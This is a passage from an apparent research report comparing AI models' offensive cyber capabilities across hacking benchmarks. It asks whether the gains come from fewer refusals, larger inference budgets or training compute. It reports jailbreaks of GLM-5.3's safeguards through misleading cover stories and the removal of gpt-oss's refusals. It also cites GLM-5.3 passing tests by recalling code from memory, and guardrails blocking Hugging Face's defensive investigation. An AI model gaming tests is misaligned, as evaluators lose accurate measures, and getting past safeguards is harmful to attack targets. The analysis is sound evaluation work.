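- It can devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from tests on real software, in which its experts supervised Astra but couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, though experts then found the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

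These tests show what Astra can do but not how much of the ability is new, because OpenAI doesn't report giving Sol the same tasks. Astra also had web access, the highest reasoning effort and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem), so it isn't clear how it would have done with a smaller inference budget.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious about Astra's ability to attack well-protected targets. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile device, but had no success against fully hardened targets. The browser exploit, for example, worked with one of the main protections turned off. These results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI's experts chose different targets, or because of the 64 subagents. If the subagents explain the difference, whether Astra counts as Critical depends partly on how much someone is willing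 to spend on running it.

Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition because the models received only a goal and had to find their own way through a hardened network. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro, says the original research AISI observed supports OpenAI's rating for both Astra models. This support is weaker than a perfect score suggests because the models gained unintended access and faced no defenders.

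### Irregular's comparison with Sol

Irregular gave both models many tasks of varying difficulty, so its evaluation shows more about how Astra differs from Sol than the range or OpenAI's expert tests do. In its main suite, FrontierCyber, a model must achieve a security goal on current software or hardware with no planted flaw.

| Irregular's test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
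| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

Sol did about equally well on FrontierCyber's Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, although one would expect more failures on the harder ones. Irregular assigned the difficulty levels by prediction, and they may be inaccurate, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Alternatively, something unrelated to difficulty may have held Sol back, such as refusals or giving up early. Irregular's post doesn't give refusal rates or token limits.

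Sol solved six of CyScenarioBench's ten long attack scenarios at least once, and Astra solved nine. Based on the average success rates, Sol succeeded in about 45 percent of its attempts at the scenarios it could solve, and Astra in about 66 percent. Astra could therefore carry out more kinds of attack, and did so more reliably even though its scenarios included harder ones.

### Could refusals still explain the gap?

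The jailbreak results don't completely rule out refusals as the cause. A well-trained model could refuse more disguised requests for harmful help while accepting more authorised tests. OpenAI says that across its safety tests Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. If Sol mistook an authorised exercise for a real attack, it might have refused tasks that Astra would attempt.

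Refusals are unlikely to explain all of the gain on FrontierCyber. For that, Sol would have had to refuse 60 percent of the challenges it could otherwise have solved, and Astra none. With Daybreak Blue access, Sol completed 66 percent of OpenAI's red-teaming tasks, so it refused at most 34 percent of them. If Sol also refused 34 percent of the FrontierCyber challenges it could have solved, it would have solved about 52 without refusals, 34 fewer than Astra. This estimate is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it leaves about two thirds of the gain unexplained by refusals.

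Refusals could explain Sol's result on Zero Energy only if its safety training had made it refuse or abandon every run. Two models from a more heavily guarded generation did so in none of their 23 completed runs. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, but the trained refusals may have remained in place, as in its July tests. Astra's trained refusals are stricter than Sol's, so any that remained should have held Astra back more.

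If Astra refused some of OpenAI's benchmark tasks, its scores understate its skill. OpenAI corrects for this in biology. On one 60-question test, Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. The system card describes no such correction for the cyber tests.

Looser refusals therefore didn't cause most of the rise from Sol to Astra. They may have contributed to earlier gains, such as those of 2024 and 2025, when the models and safeguards were different.

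### Tokens, compute and the kind of training

A larger inference budget isn't a good explanation for the rise either, at least on SRE-Bench, where Astra scored 30 points higher than Sol with about a quarter as many output tokens.

Better use of tokens probably explains part of the rise, and perhaps much of the difference on Zero Energy if Sol's budget was tight. The difference on SRE-Bench is harder to explain this way, because Sol solved fewer tasks despite using more tokens. As on AISI's CTF suites, the newer model seems to use tokens more efficiently and also to be able to solve more tasks.

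Outsiders can't tell how much of that is due to additional training compute. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on over 100,000 GPUs, but doesn't give the training time needed to estimate the total compute.

The smaller models in the GPT-6 family are weak evidence that scale matters. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September, use the same types of data and training as Astra, yet it rates both only High in cyber skill. If the types of data and training alone explained Astra's ability, one might expect the two models to come closer to it. But the models could have received very different amounts of each kind of training, and a company can make a cheaper model in several ways. Both also refuse more of the jailbreak prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so stricter refusals don't require the strongest model.

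The content of Astra's training could also have raised its capability. OpenAI has been adding simulated security environments, some based on real user activity, to teach its models to act as well as answer safely. This practice might also make a model better at security work in general, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

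## GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and gpt-oss: fewer safeguards without the highest scores

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor while refusing more. Open-weight models, by contrast, refuse few of the tasks in hacking tests, and anyone can run them without classifiers or account restrictions. Yet in most tests, the best open-weight models have neither outscored closed models with their safeguards on nor scored about the same as closed models with their safeguards off. If refusals were the main thing holding scores down, they should have done both.

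Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) makes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, DeepSeek makes V4-Pro, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is much weaker, but OpenAI tested it with and without its trained refusals.

### What open-weight models refuse

These models refuse some requests, mostly ones that state a harmful purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak prompt added. It refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks it was given from ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

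AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeat attempts. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, but Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that it agreed to 64 percent of them when Anthropic's testers added a misleading cover story.

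The refusal rate *r* in the identity is therefore close to zero for these models on hacking benchmarks, so their scores should be close to their offensive capability at the given budget. But the evidence for GLM-5.2 is thin, because a model that refuses none of ten tasks could still have a true refusal rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI's July 2026 comparison uses 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, a subset whose results can be compared with older ones. Eight are at expert level, 19 are at practitioner level, and the other 43 are easier. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same limit as in the time-horizon series.

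GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Based on the same results, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places V4-Pro lower, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

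The small token limit doesn't seem to cause the lag. AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The lag on cyber ranges is longer. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each at The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

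AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Going by the midpoints, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 over roughly a year. Open-weight models would have made in 12 months the progress that took closed models about 14.5 months. This is a rough calculation from a handful of models, but it suggests that open-weight models have been improving at least as fast as closed ones.

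A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in skill, because the best closed models may have improved a great deal since they were at the same level. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both far above AISI's earlier trend, came out in April, two months before GLM-5.2. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

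If testers gave every model the same amount of money instead of the same number of tokens, V4-Pro could make about 71 attempts at The Last Ones for each attempt by Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help mainly with tasks that V4-Pro already solves occasionally.

### US CAISI's tests with the closed models' classifiers off

AISI doesn't say in its post whether the closed models had their safeguards on. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards but left every model's refusal training in place.

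| CAISI's test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of flags captured | 21.4% | not reported | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive, difficult CTF tasks | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| OTIS AIME 2025, school mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

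All three closed models beat GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests. Any refusals left in the closed models could only have lowered their scores, so if GLM-5.2 refused nothing, the gap in offensive capability is at least as wide as the gap in scores. If GLM-5.2 instead refused 26 percent of the ExploitBench tasks, the highest rate consistent with the ten-task check, it would have scored about 29 percent without refusals, still 9 points below Opus 4.8.

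Inference budget doesn't explain the gap either. CAISI gave every model 300 messages per task on ExploitBench. On CTF Archive, it set a limit of one million weighted tokens, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a much lower rate.

To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method estimates a capability *θᵢ* for each model and a difficulty *δⱼ* for each task. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

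> *pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

CAISI reports capability on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points ahead solves 91 percent of them. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, as AISI also found on its narrow tasks.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, first as a hosted service. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited UK AISI and CAISI to a few tests. They again disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests.

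| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Two figures in this table come from news coverage. The 76.2 percent is from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post article, and the zero for GLM-5.2 is from The Decoder. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 2.6 points higher here than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Neither document explains the difference, which is small compared with GLM-5.2's gap to the leading models.

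Kimi K3 rarely completed an attack. It captured about a third of the flags but never managed to run its own code, the step that lets an attacker take over the target. On The Last Ones, it completed the full attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access. Its overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

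### gpt-oss with and without refusals

CAISI left the models' refusal training in place, and this training could hide some skill even in a model that never openly refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They wanted to know how dangerous an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing could make the model.

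The researchers made one version that no longer refused harmful requests and another with extra training in hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 CTF tasks, giving it a terminal and a web browser, and held back a set of professional-level tasks for the final test. They compared all versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models.

| Model | Professional CTF tasks | Cyber ranges without hints |
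|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, near-final version | Below o3 | 0% |
| gpt-oss without refusals | Below o3 | 0% |
| gpt-oss with cyber training | Slightly above the near-final version, within the margin of error; below o3 | 0% |
| o3 | Highest | 0% |

Removing refusals from gpt-oss brought no meaningful gain because the model never refused on the cyber tests, even with its refusal training. It still did worse than o3, which refused 0.7 percent of the time.

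The study's biology results show that its method can reveal ability hidden by refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals and added biology practice, it scored above the human expert baseline. In cyber, the method revealed no hidden ability.

This seems to conflict with the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, whose testers saw "soft refusals" from gpt-oss-120b on Cybench. Wallace and colleagues may have counted similar behaviour as giving up too soon, which they list among the model's common failures. But if soft refusals had lowered gpt-oss's score much, the version without refusals should have scored noticeably higher.

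The extra cyber training did little because most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, and abandoning promising approaches, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. The web browser also made little difference. Even the version of the model trained to use it didn't do so in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent.

Wallace and colleagues also tried larger inference budgets. In one set-up, the model proposed several next actions at each step and picked the best. This and the other additional methods they tried never added more than four percentage points. They then estimated how many tries at each professional CTF task the model would need to solve 75 percent of them at least once, using the formula

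> success after *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single try, and *α* describes how much the tries resemble each other. It is 1 if the tries are independent and lower if a model tends to repeat the same mistakes. The answer was 367 tries.

A hypothetical model that succeeds on 20 percent of single tries would need 7 tries to reach a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the tries were independent, but about 440 if *α* were 0.3.

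These tests repeat or select attempts rather than letting one attempt run for much longer, so they don't rule out gains like those AISI later saw at 50 million tokens. They are consistent with AISI's finding that models from before November 2025 made poor use of extra budget.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because the study contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The researchers acknowledge that their training set was small and their scaffold simple, so a determined attacker might have got better results from the model. The finding about refusals doesn't depend much on either limitation.

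The study is now more useful as a baseline than as a guide to what open-weight models can do. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five ranges without hints, although four were rated easy. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones. The ranges differ, but it's hard to attribute this progress to fewer refusals, since gpt-oss already had none on OpenAI's tests.

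### What open-weight models have reached since

GLM-5.3 brought open-weight models much closer to closed ones. Z.ai announced it in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as a temporary guardrail and says vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time.

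Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a separate Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

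Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3's skill at developing exploits as more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos Preview on one measure, but that doesn't put it at the frontier. By the summer, the leading closed models could run their own code on about half of the ExploitBench flaws in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of cases. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that models with advanced cyber capabilities need restricted access, so it has a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is.

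Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag vary. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites an estimate of around four months from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index and finds a longer lag. Different benchmarks may explain part of the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI built its index mostly from exploit-writing tests, while CAISI's score also includes CTF tasks, on which GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.8.

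Open-weight models are improving quickly on Irregular's long attack scenarios but still trail leading closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025. In August 2026, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once and refused no offensive task. Realtid reports that, on slightly different sets of scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12.

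In another Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code recalled from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, which makes those successes weaker evidence of skill.

Two commercial tests from November show a narrower gap, or none. Vals AI, an evaluation company, had models try to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted-access version of GPT-6 Sol met about 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17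 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, so the comparison understates how far DeepSeek was behind the frontier.

In the other test, an open-weight model scored highest. The Israeli firm A Security built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and ran its own attack system with each of seven models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The open-weight GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both found 86 percent.

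This is the best evidence here for the prediction that lightly guarded models should lead, but it's limited. With 14 flaws, the difference between 93 and 86 percent is a single flaw. The models had three runs each, the attack system supplied much of the structure, and the test included neither Astra nor any Anthropic model. It did include GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than both Chinese models. Sol refuses most exploit-writing tasks on its default settings, so refusals could have lowered its score, but the test report gives no refusal rates.

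Open-weight models may well give an ordinary user more offensive help than stronger closed ones. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack, but the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work as a suspected exploit attempt. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

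### Why the gap doesn't show that compute is the cause

The comparisons don't show that higher spending on training compute explains the closed models' lead, because the models also differ in their training data, their developers' methods, and how much they were trained on security tasks.

CAISI's software results suggest that the gap is mostly general rather than specific to hacking. The three closed models beat GLM-5.2 by 19 to 38 points on PortBench, where models have no obvious reason to refuse, and by 17 to 36 points on ExploitBench. The gap disappears on school mathematics, but every model scores at least 97 percent there, so the test couldn't show one. This pattern fits a general weakness at long tasks with tools, similar to the one that held back gpt-oss. Either more compute or better training environments could fix such a weakness.

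The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs, may also explain why Kimi K3 trails so far on exploits. If the other model declines to write exploits, its outputs would contain few examples to learn from. Guardrails on closed models could therefore reduce the offensive capability of open-weight models trained on their outputs. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on Kimi K3.

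The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is the closest to a controlled one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". If so, pretraining compute can't explain why GLM-5.3 writes exploits so much better. A drop in refusals is an equally poor explanation, since GLM-5.2 already refused none of the exploit tasks CAISI checked.

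Total training compute could still explain GLM-5.3's gain in cyber capability. Z.ai says it scaled up post-training, which presumably took more computation. But Axios reports that the company also trained the model specifically on cyber tasks. The title of Z.ai's announcement calls the cyber capabilities "emergent", which suggests they were a by-product of better coding. Z.ai could test whether the extra post-training or the cyber tasks mattered more by giving GLM-5.2's base model the same amount of post-training as GLM-5.3 without those tasks.

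## GPT-4.5, the reasoning models and Grok 4: what training-compute estimates can show

Training compute is the hardest of the three explanations to test, because developers rarely say how much they used. Outsiders have estimated it for some 2025 models, at least well enough to rank a few of them. If training compute were the main cause of hacking skill, the models trained with the most compute should score highest.

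### How outsiders estimate training compute

The usual estimate for pretraining is

> *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations (FLOP), *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them, *N* is the number of active parameters.

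*How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the inputs for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

> 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same discussion puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times as much, or roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is much less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's parameter count or the amount of text it was trained on.

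A parameter count alone doesn't narrow an estimate of training compute much. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists xAI's Grok 4 as a mixture of experts with 1.7 trillion parameters and undisclosed training data. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with every parameter active and 1.5 × 10²⁵ with only a tenth active.

Prices are another clue to model size. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, notes that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. The higher prices probably reflect a larger model, but they also include OpenAI's profit margin.

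### Why reinforcement learning weakens the estimates

The formula doesn't work for reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at each task, the developer's software scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes more. To estimate the total compute, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many it learned from. Developers rarely publish any of this.

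Estimating training compute from pretraining alone hardly mattered while post-training was a small part of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and an estimate based on pretraining alone would miss half the total. Epoch AI expected that growth rate to last little more than a year.

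It's also debatable what to count as a model's training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's training compute should then count towards the small one's. Estimates for individual models normally leave out experiments, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users.

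### GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 in order

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest language model. GPT-4.5 lacks the extra training that reasoning models get. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini followed in April, and GPT-5 in August.

Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. It attributes the change to new post-training techniques, which allowed roughly a tenfold cut in pretraining for the same performance. In its illustration, which uses very round numbers, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million. A footnote in the same article estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which it says cost around $500 million.

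Epoch AI gives only an upper limit for o3's training compute, which is three times GPT-4's. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. If both are right, GPT-4.5 used more than three times as much compute as o3.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, give the percentage of CTF tasks that each model solved at least once in a set number of attempts.

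| Model | Type | Attempts | High-school level | Collegiate level | Professional level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | Conventional | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The test settings for GPT-4.5 and o3 match closely. OpenAI (2025) describes over 100 public challenges for GPT-4.5, with 16 runs per challenge and a standard set of hacking tools. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* repeats this almost word for word, omitting only a requirement that each challenge come with a rough solution guide, so the sets may differ slightly. Neither description gives a token limit.

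GPT-4.5 had much more training compute than o3 but solved 2 percent of the professional tasks, compared with 59 percent for o3.

GPT-5's score comes from a different set of tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (July 2025) says that OpenAI had replaced many of the challenges and that models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower on the new set. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports 27 percent for GPT-5 without stating the difficulty level. OpenAI soon afterwards decided to focus on professional tasks, so the figure probably refers to those.

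GPT-5 does better than GPT-4.5 whether its 27 percent is for professional tasks or an average over all three levels. In the first case, it compares with GPT-4.5's 2 percent on an easier set. In the second, GPT-4.5's average of 24 percent on the old set would drop to between 12 and 17 percent on the new one. The same conversion lowers o3's 59 percent on professional tasks to between 30 and 41 percent, so GPT-5 looks about level with o3 or slightly behind it.

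Other testers rated GPT-5 more highly. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in elite CTF competitions, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93 percent of the human competitors. XBOW (2025), which sells automated penetration testing, reports that its agent's results more than doubled with GPT-5. Irregular considered the model better than its predecessors but still not a dependable offensive tool. These assessments don't necessarily conflict, because the scaffolds and tasks differed so much. If OpenAI's test underrated GPT-5, the model's lead over GPT-4.5 is probably larger than that test showed.

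### Refusals and longer attempts as causes of the gap

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 with its refusal training in place, so refusals could have lowered its score. But to have o3's skill and still score as it did, GPT-4.5 would have had to refuse about 97 percent of the professional tasks it could solve, on all 12 attempts. It solved 53 percent of the high-school tasks, so it can have refused at most 47 percent of them on every attempt. GPT-4.5 complied with 85 percent of harmless text prompts that sound dangerous, and o1 with 92 percent. When harmless requests combined text and images, GPT-4.5 complied with 31 percent and o1 with 96 percent. The text-only result is more relevant because models work on the CTF tasks by running commands on a computer without a graphical display.

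OpenAI also ran helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini on a cyber range that imitates a small online shop. No version completed the attack unaided or with hints, so removing refusals wasn't enough there either.

Longer attempts are a more plausible part of the explanation. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought, so they normally use more tokens per attempt than conventional models. OpenAI attributes the improvement of o3 and o4-mini over earlier reasoning models to better use of tools and long runs. Training made long runs useful, but the gain appears only if the tester allows them.

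GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, scored 76 percent on OpenAI's CTF tasks, up from GPT-5's 27 percent three months earlier. In *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI names the model's better handling of long tasks as a primary cause of the improvement. During the evaluation, the model could continue through up to ten context windows, compacting its record as it went.

Irregular also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without making full use of compaction, and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved 26 of 41 challenges, and GPT-5 solved 29. This suggests that much of the new skill appears only in long runs, but it doesn't prove that compaction caused the 49-point rise, because Irregular's tasks differ from OpenAI's.

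### What GPT-4.5's extra compute bought

GPT-4.5 did poorly on professional tasks, but its extra compute seems to have helped on high-school and collegiate ones. The best available comparison is GPT-4o, which OpenAI post-trained with similar methods but gave far less pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored 53 percent on high-school tasks, compared with 19 percent for GPT-4o, and 16 percent on collegiate tasks, compared with 0 percent.

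The extra attempts explain little of that rise. On average, each additional attempt adds no more to the score than the ones before it, so two more could have raised GPT-4o's 19 percent to 23 percent at most. OpenAI may have changed some of the tasks between the two tests, but GPT-4.5 also did slightly better than o1 on the two easier levels, even though o1 was trained to reason. More pretraining seems to have helped with the easier tasks and made almost no difference on the professional ones.

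By tmychow's estimate, GPT-4.5 did at least as well on general benchmarks as its pretraining compute would predict, so it was not simply a failed training run. tmychow estimated how scores rise with compute from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them.

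GPT-4.5 was also weak at long practical tasks outside hacking. METR briefly tested an earlier version of the model on autonomy and AI research skills, and OpenAI reports that it performed between GPT-4o and o1. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI was disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

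The compute explanation could still hold if post-training compute matters more than the total. This fits the results, since the models with the most reinforcement learning did best on professional tasks. But reasoning models also differ from GPT-4.5 in the kind and content of their training, so the results don't show that the amount of compute was responsible.

Another reply is to count all the compute a company uses for research. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Counted this way, compute and scores rise together again, but the claim is no longer only about the compute used to train the model. Experiments help a company find better training methods, and if those methods produce a better model from a smaller training run,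 the improvement comes from the methods.

This comparison therefore contradicts the strong form of the training-compute explanation, provided Epoch AI has ranked the models' training compute correctly. An error in its estimates would have to be large to change the conclusion. Even if o3 had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, two models with equal compute would have scored 59 and 2 percent.

### Grok 4

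Grok 4 is another test of whether training compute drives cyber capability, because Epoch AI's cost figures suggest it used at least as much as GPT-4.5. After Grok 4 launched in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI hadn't published a safety report for it. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. It includes tests of whether Grok 4 answers harmful requests, completes malicious tasks and lets attackers hijack it through the tools it uses. These mostly measure how willing the model is to cause harm and how easily someone can manipulate it, and a model can do badly on such tests without being good at hacking.

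Quesma's *BinaryAudit / grok-4* reports independent results from a benchmark in which models look for hidden backdoors in compiled programs. Grok 4 passed 29 percent of 98 runs and ranked 22nd of 23 models. Even this low score may overstate its ability to find backdoors, because, judging by the task names, about three quarters of its passes came from programs with no backdoor or from exercises in decompiling code.

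This is weak evidence against the compute explanation. Finding a backdoor is defensive work, though it needs some of the same skills as an attack. The ranking also mixes models of different ages, and some newer ones may have had more training compute than Grok 4. Still, a very large training run evidently didn't guarantee a good result.

### Fitting cyber scores to compute or general ability

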